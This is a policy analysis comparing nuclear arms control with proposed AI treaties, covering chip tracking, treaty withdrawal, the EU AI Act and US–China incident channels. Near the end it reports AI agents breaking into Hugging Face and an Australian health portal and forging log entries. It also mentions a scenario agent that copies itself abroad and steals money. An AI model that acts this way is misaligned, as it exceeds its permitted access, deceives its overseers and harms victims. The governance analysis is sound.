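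In a 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a way to verify compliance that limited what inspectors could learn. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The final treaty relied on more limited visits and on a sensor outside a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

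Coe and Vaynman support their account with government documents in which officials weigh these risks, so they didn't simply fit it to the outcomes. Still, they chose the three periods they studied, and officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons may use espionage as a respectable excuse. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their own military had objected more to hide incompetence than to protect secrets. The theory probably identifies the main cause of many failures, but not all of them.

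It also fits the 2015 deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman replied that a deal with perfect monitoring might have been too dangerous for Iran to sign, because inspectors at the bases could have identified targets for a later attack.

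### Are AI chips like uranium?

People who propose an IAEA for AI usually treat chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Both are scarce physical inputs made in advanced factories, but they differ in several ways that matter to an inspector.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Enrichment or reprocessing plants in about a dozen countries | One company makes around 90% of the most advanced processors |
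| Signs an inspector can look for | Radiation, and traces that remain on surfaces for years | Serial numbers, heat and electricity use |
| Civilian use | Power stations rarely need weapons-grade material | Businesses use the same chips for harmless work |
| Dangerous quantity | About 25 kg of uranium-235, a stable yardstick | Falls as training methods improve |
| Product | Each bomb uses up material | Anyone who has a finished model can copy it |

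Supporters of the analogy have a good case on production. Uranium ore is found in many countries and states have built centrifuges in secret, but no state could secretly build factories like the Taiwanese ones that make the best chips. A register of chips could also work much like material accounting. If factories have made 10 million chips, those in declared data centres and those inspectors have seen destroyed should add up to 10 million.

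However, the measurement problem is worse for chips than for uranium. If 1% of those 10 million chips went missing, the 100,000 missing chips would be enough for a hundred secret clusters of 1,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that intelligence agencies could find a cluster of that size. Chips also leave no radioactive traces for inspectors to find.

An even greater difference is that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by an estimated factor of three each year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell as fast, a bomb that needs 25 kg of uranium-235 today would need less than 1 kg in three years, and the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material would soon be useless. A treaty may be able to restrict research into better methods, as supporters reply, but the IAEA has no experience of policing ideas, so the analogy offers little help.

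Coe and Vaynman think a ban on making fissile material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the production plants are few, large and slow, while weapons work can take place on many military bases. They also think warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons, which are hard to tell apart from civilian software. They don't discuss AI, but a large data centre resembles a warship or an enrichment plant, while the program running inside it is much closer to a cyber weapon.

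States might therefore be able to count large data centres by satellite without much cooperation. Checking what the chips are computing would require access to code, data and perhaps the model itself. Companies consider some of this their most valuable secret, and governments may use some of it for intelligence or defence. The missile sensor is an encouraging precedent because it let inspectors check one fact while revealing little else. A secure mechanism in a chip would work the same way if it reported only the size of a training run.

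Scher and colleagues' treaty may also make the underlying problem worse, because a government that distrusts its rivals could see the register of declared data centres as a list of targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the treaty reduces how much monitoring a state can safely accept, just when rapid AI progress means its rivals need more.

The analogy with nuclear inspections therefore holds fairly well for tracking chips but poorly for checking what they are used for. Its supporters could accept this and still argue that a limited inspectorate is better than none, and the North Korean freeze supports that argument. But the IAEA's record does not justify a scenario that mentions the agency and then assumes that nobody cheats.

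### How states leave

A state that no longer wants limits doesn't have to cheat, because most arms control treaties let members withdraw. The 1987 missile treaty, Coe and Vaynman's example of successful compromise, ended in 2019. The United States had accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew after failing to change Russia's behaviour.

New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The two governments had extended it by five years just before it was due to expire on February 5, 2021, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA. President Putin had offered to respect the main limits for another year, but the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* reports that President Trump didn't accept and said he wanted a new agreement that included China.

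Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries still said they would keep to the treaty's limits, and satellites could partly check whether they did. The limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years, then ended for lack of a political decision. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that experts mostly discuss how rivals can prove compliance without exposing themselves to spies. He thinks the first question is why adversaries negotiate at all.

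Threats from non-members can also drive states out of a treaty. The 1997 convention against landmines lets a member leave on six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they feared an invasion after its attack on Ukraine. They are law-abiding democracies, but their years of high compliance were little guide to how they would behave once they considered the banned weapon useful. Countries might leave an AI treaty for the same reason if a neighbour outside it started to build superintelligence.

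The convention is meant to stop members from leaving when they are most tempted to. If a country is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. Ukraine, which was already fighting, announced in 2025 that it would suspend the treaty instead, although the text doesn't provide for suspension.

A state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that forced it to leave. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that Iranian members of parliament were considering withdrawal. Ten days later, according to vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026), a senior member said the withdrawal bills were drafted and registered, and parliament would pass them urgently if the country's leaders decided to leave.

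Under Scher and colleagues' rule, a state must surrender its large clusters of chips before leaving. A similar rule for nuclear material might have stopped North Korea from using what it produced as a member, if anyone had been willing to enforce it. Such a rule would be difficult to apply to Iran today, because the inspectors who would have to collect the uranium don't know how much of it survives or where all of it is.

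## What states have agreed on AI and what they do

No AI treaty is in force yet, so no state can cheat on one or withdraw from one. Governments have signed a convention on AI, created a UN panel and issued declarations at four summits. The United States and China have promised each other talks, and the European Union (EU) has an AI law that provides for fines.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Who takes part | Who checks compliance | Penalty |
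|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Only once in force | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | A conference of member governments, which can't start work yet | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | All UN members may take part in the Dialogue | Nobody | None |
| Summit declarations | No | 28 countries and the EU at the first, over 80 countries at the fourth | Nobody | None |
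| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Two governments | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | No | The US government and six companies | An outside auditor | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes | 27 countries, and companies that sell AI in them | The European Commission and national authorities | Fines and loss of market access |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature what it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did in May 2026.

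The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU's ratification doesn't count toward those three because the EU isn't a member state, so three of the 15 member states that have signed must still ratify, along with one other signatory. If all four did so in December 2026, the convention would take effect on April 1, 2027.

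Ratification has been slow, but not unusually so. The same organisation's convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, took two years and seven months to enter into force. At that pace, the AI convention would take effect in April 2027. The delay alone is weak evidence that governments have lost interest.

The convention's exemptions matter more than the delay. The treaty asks governments to assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain about them and consider banning some uses. But it doesn't apply to national defence, and members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development, unless testing a system might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could train a dangerous model and keep it in its own data centre without the treaty applying. Most scenarios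 that depend on a treaty need it to work at that stage.

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of officials from the member governments, will review how well those governments carry it out. Portfolio notes that the conference will not be a court and will have no power to impose sanctions. It could still develop shared expectations of what the treaty requires, which may be one reason governments hesitate to ratify.

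Portfolio also discusses Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing and don't have to change their laws. Signing still has some legal effect, because the general law of treaties forbids a signatory from defeating a treaty's purpose before ratifying it.

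The EU was the first party to ratify the convention, but complying with it will change the EU's conduct very little. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU promises to apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which was already in force when the EU signed the convention.

### The UN panel and the summits

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise research without telling governments what to do, and it covers only non-military AI. It closely resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

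A panel of this kind requires less of states than the other three bodies Ho and colleagues describe, since it inspects nothing and sets no rules. Because the American government voted against even this, it seems unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to its companies' data centres without a serious change in circumstances.

Governments have also held four large summits on AI. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. China didn't sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris in February 2025. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, which was mostly about sharing the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary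 cooperation. The head of the American delegation said at that summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi text, roughly three times as many as at Bletchley. The increase isn't necessarily progress. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow agreements applies here, because a government loses nothing by endorsing a text that requires no change in its behavior.

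### The EU's power to fine

The EU's AI Act is the only arrangement in the table that lets an authority outside a company's home country punish the company for its conduct on AI. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Providers must document their models and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing the threshold only brings extra duties, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at a tenth of that amount.

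The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If skipping a safety evaluation let that company release a product a few months early and earn an extra €1 billion, the fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, which is probably a stronger deterrent for a large company.

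The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model yet. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of fines doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to act. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

Mondaq reports that the EU amended its AI rules in July 2026 to postpone certain obligations, mostly for high-risk uses, because of difficulties in implementing them. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place. Delaying obligations to give firms and regulators time to prepare is a much milder concession than the one in *Silicon Blackmail*, in which American companies force the EU to weaken its data rules.

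The Act is also an odd precedent for a treaty between rivals, because it governs companies that want to sell to Europeans and exempts military and national security uses. It would not restrict a system that a government built for its own intelligence agency.

### Two years without talks

The United States and China matter most for any limit on advanced AI, and they have held only a few official meetings about it. The first took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists US officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese officials from the foreign ministry, science ministry, internet regulator and Communist Party. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the Americans sent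 technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue, given how quickly the technology was developing.

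The channel broke down because of an election, as in *Unstable Pause*, rather than because of cheating or failed talks. An institution with its own staff and budget would have been harder to lose this way.

### Did the November exchange happen?

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Chinese and US officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Days later, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

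*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the United States and China published about their AI dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". They also gave the dialogue different names, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". These differences are small, but neither text defines an incident or commits either country to restrain its own AI development.

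On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents discussed AI when they met on November 19, so both governments could claim to have kept the promise. But no public account describes a separate November session of the dialogue with delegations and an agenda, and it is unclear whether officials exchanged any testing methods.

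For comparison, the two presidents also agreed at their May summit to create a Board of Trade, which began operating in late September. Its agriculture working group met in Beijing on November 23 and 24, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The two governments can evidently set up a working body within six months when they want to. Farm exporters press them to do so, much as exporters help make trade treaties work, but AI safety has no comparable group whose income depends on the talks.

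### What would count as an incident

Two days before the presidents met, the incident channel was still little more than an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

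The choice of threshold can determine whether a government has to give a warning at all. In *Diplomacy*, the agent Nova copies itself to rented servers abroad and steals about $140,000. If some of the servers were in China, Triolo's rule would require an American warning within the first hours, but Chan's might never require one, because the harm was so small. An early warning is most useful before anyone knows how bad an incident will become, which favours the lower threshold. But a low threshold would also produce many alerts about trivial events, and a government might be reluctant to admit each time that a domestic company had lost control of its software.

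Triolo also notes that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the American official on the hotline might learn about an incident from the news. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

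### A promise about military AI

The most definite result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account is also much vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to weapons, superintelligence or both.

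*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted at the end of November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It would be extremely hard to monitor, because a missile looks the same whether an officer chose the target or took five seconds to approve a computer's choice, and a human was involved in both cases. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides defined which decisions humans must make.

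The promise may still have some value. If Chinese and American officers each believe the other side keeps people in charge, they may fear an automatic attack less and be less tempted to automate their own response. But the promise would work only if each country trusted the other, because neither could catch the other breaking it.

### Chips, guardrails and China's proposed organisation

While the United States was negotiating over incidents, its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. It did so on November 16, three days before the presidents met. According to The Straits Times, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China was trying to develop its own.

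Export controls are the strongest action any government has taken on AI inputs, and they resemble the non-proliferation that Emery-Xu and colleagues considered most feasible. But one country imposes them on another, and they don't limit what American companies may build. They may also make a later treaty harder to verify, because if they push China to build a complete supply chain of its own, the inspectors Scher and colleagues describe would have to track chips from Chinese factories as well. Trump raised part of this problem when he told reporters, "China makes chips too" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

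Trump has made mixed statements about AI regulation. According to VOA, he has declared that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence and anything that would stifle it. Yet on November 20 he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", which KJZZ describes as a new move for him. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Given this announcement, a forecaster should probably raise the chance of a US–China agreement slightly, but a scenario writer can't yet treat the guardrails as an institution.

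At home, the US government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The auditors could eventually produce the kind of records an international inspector would need. But the accord gives no foreign government the right to see those records, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty.

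China has been more welcoming to international bodies, at least in public. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to the technology. This is easier for China to offer than inspections, because it would spread AI and increase Chinese influence over standards without requiring China to stop any training run. If the United States stayed out, the organisation also couldn't moderate the race between the two countries. China's support for it is therefore poor evidence that China would accept limits on its own most advanced systems.

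### AI agents that broke into outside systems

Two incidents in 2026 resembled ones scenario writers had imagined. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done with false log entries. The Australian government later reported that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into an official health data portal.

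The timing of the first incident suggests that an incident channel would need to accept reports from victims as well as developers. The attack took place between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. A rule requiring developers to report such incidents at once would have produced no report for a week after the attack ended, because the developer didn't yet know.

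The Australian case is the cleaner test of international institutions, since an American company's software entered a foreign government's system. None of the arrangements in the table gave Australia much help:

- The Council of Europe's conference hasn't started work, and Australia hasn't signed the convention.
- The UN panel summarises research and has no power to investigate.
- The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing.
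- The European Commission can investigate a model sold in Europe, but not on Australia's behalf.

An older treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, comes closer. Australia and the United States both belong to it, and its members help each other investigate break-ins. But the convention is about people who gain access intentionally, so if nobody told the agent to enter the portal, it is unclear who committed the crime.

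No international body is known to have investigated either incident or penalized anyone. The European Commission may have received a report about the Hugging Face incident, since the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But such reports are confidential, and the reporting requirement might not cover an unreleased model.

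Most of the response came from companies and private researchers. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation. US senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. These steps were useful, but OpenAI could decide for itself how long to pause, and a senator's inquiry serves American voters rather than Australian patients.

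Countries usually handle accidents themselves, even in fields with strong international rules, so the incidents do not show that a world agency is needed. When an American-built aircraft crashes in Australia, Australia leads the investigation, and ICAO's rules entitle the United States to send a representative because the aircraft was designed and built there. Both countries know these roles before the crash. An equivalent rule for AI would let the country where the harm occurred lead the investigation and oblige the developer's government to help it obtain the logs. The rule would require no inspectors or limits on training, so it might be among the easiest to agree on. It would also give countries a shared procedure for investigating attacks, which RAND's players lacked when they had to decide whether to blame China.

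### Scoring promises about AI

Researchers have rarely measured whether states keep their international promises on AI, partly because the promises are vague. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores how well members of the G7, a group of large democracies, comply with selected summit commitments, including some on digital technology and AI. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none. The researchers then convert the average score to a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50%.

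This conversion can make modest results look impressive. If four of the seven countries fully kept a promise and three only began to, the average of 0.57 would be published as 79%. The promise might also have been easy to keep, since a government that pledged to "promote" safe AI could comply by holding a conference.

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) listed 45 AI requirements that US laws and presidential orders had placed on federal agencies, then searched public records for evidence that the agencies had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40%, even though most of the requirements were paperwork and no foreign rival was trying to deceive anyone. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it. Still, a scenario in which a treaty binds a country's whole government as soon as the president signs it should allow for agencies failing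 to carry it out, as well as for cheating.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on whether they had kept eight promises made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a finished model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

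That last result may be too harsh, because a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. But outsiders can't tell excellent security from none unless somebody checks. The same promise to secure model weights would be vital in a treaty, because a thief who copied the weights would get the finished model without the computing power that inspectors were counting.

### Weak, moderate or strong?

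The scenario studies provide several scales for classifying what states have agreed and done. In Kilian and colleagues' scale, weak governance includes preparation that "stays the same as today", where "today" was 2022. Moderate governance means stronger norms and more consolidated institutions, and strong governance includes verification.

| Level | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
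| Weak | Governments react to incidents after the fact; the US rejects global governance; no AI treaty is in force | None of the arrangements in the first table existed in 2022 |
| Moderate | Over 80 countries endorsed a declaration; the US and China agreed to an incident channel; the EU can fine companies | The new bodies overlap without consolidating, and the two leading powers disagree about most of them |
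| Strong | The European Commission can examine and withdraw models | Nobody verifies what any state does, and military AI is exempt almost everywhere |

"Weak" is the best description for a scenario about transformative AI. Apart from companies' preparations for the AI Act, it is hard to name a training run, a chip purchase or a military project that any of these arrangements has changed. "Strong" is clearly wrong, but someone who counts agreements rather than changes in conduct would choose "moderate", since norms are stronger than in 2022. "Moderate" may also be fair for consumer protection in Europe.

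The other scales mostly give the same result. On the British scale of cooperation, the present seems closest to 2, the score for *Open Frontier*, in which the world is largely split into American and Chinese spheres. The Council of Europe convention falls short of the Centre for Future Generations' definition of a multilateral agreement. It has 21 signatories and the definition requires 20 members, but China hasn't signed, the treaty isn't in force, and it contains no limit on development.

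Four more ratifications would bring the convention into force but would not affect the race between the United States and China. A written threshold for the incident channel, with named officials at both ends and a duty on companies to report to them, would probably have a larger effect, even though it would be a smaller diplomatic event. Trump and Xi were due to have another chance to agree on such a threshold in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
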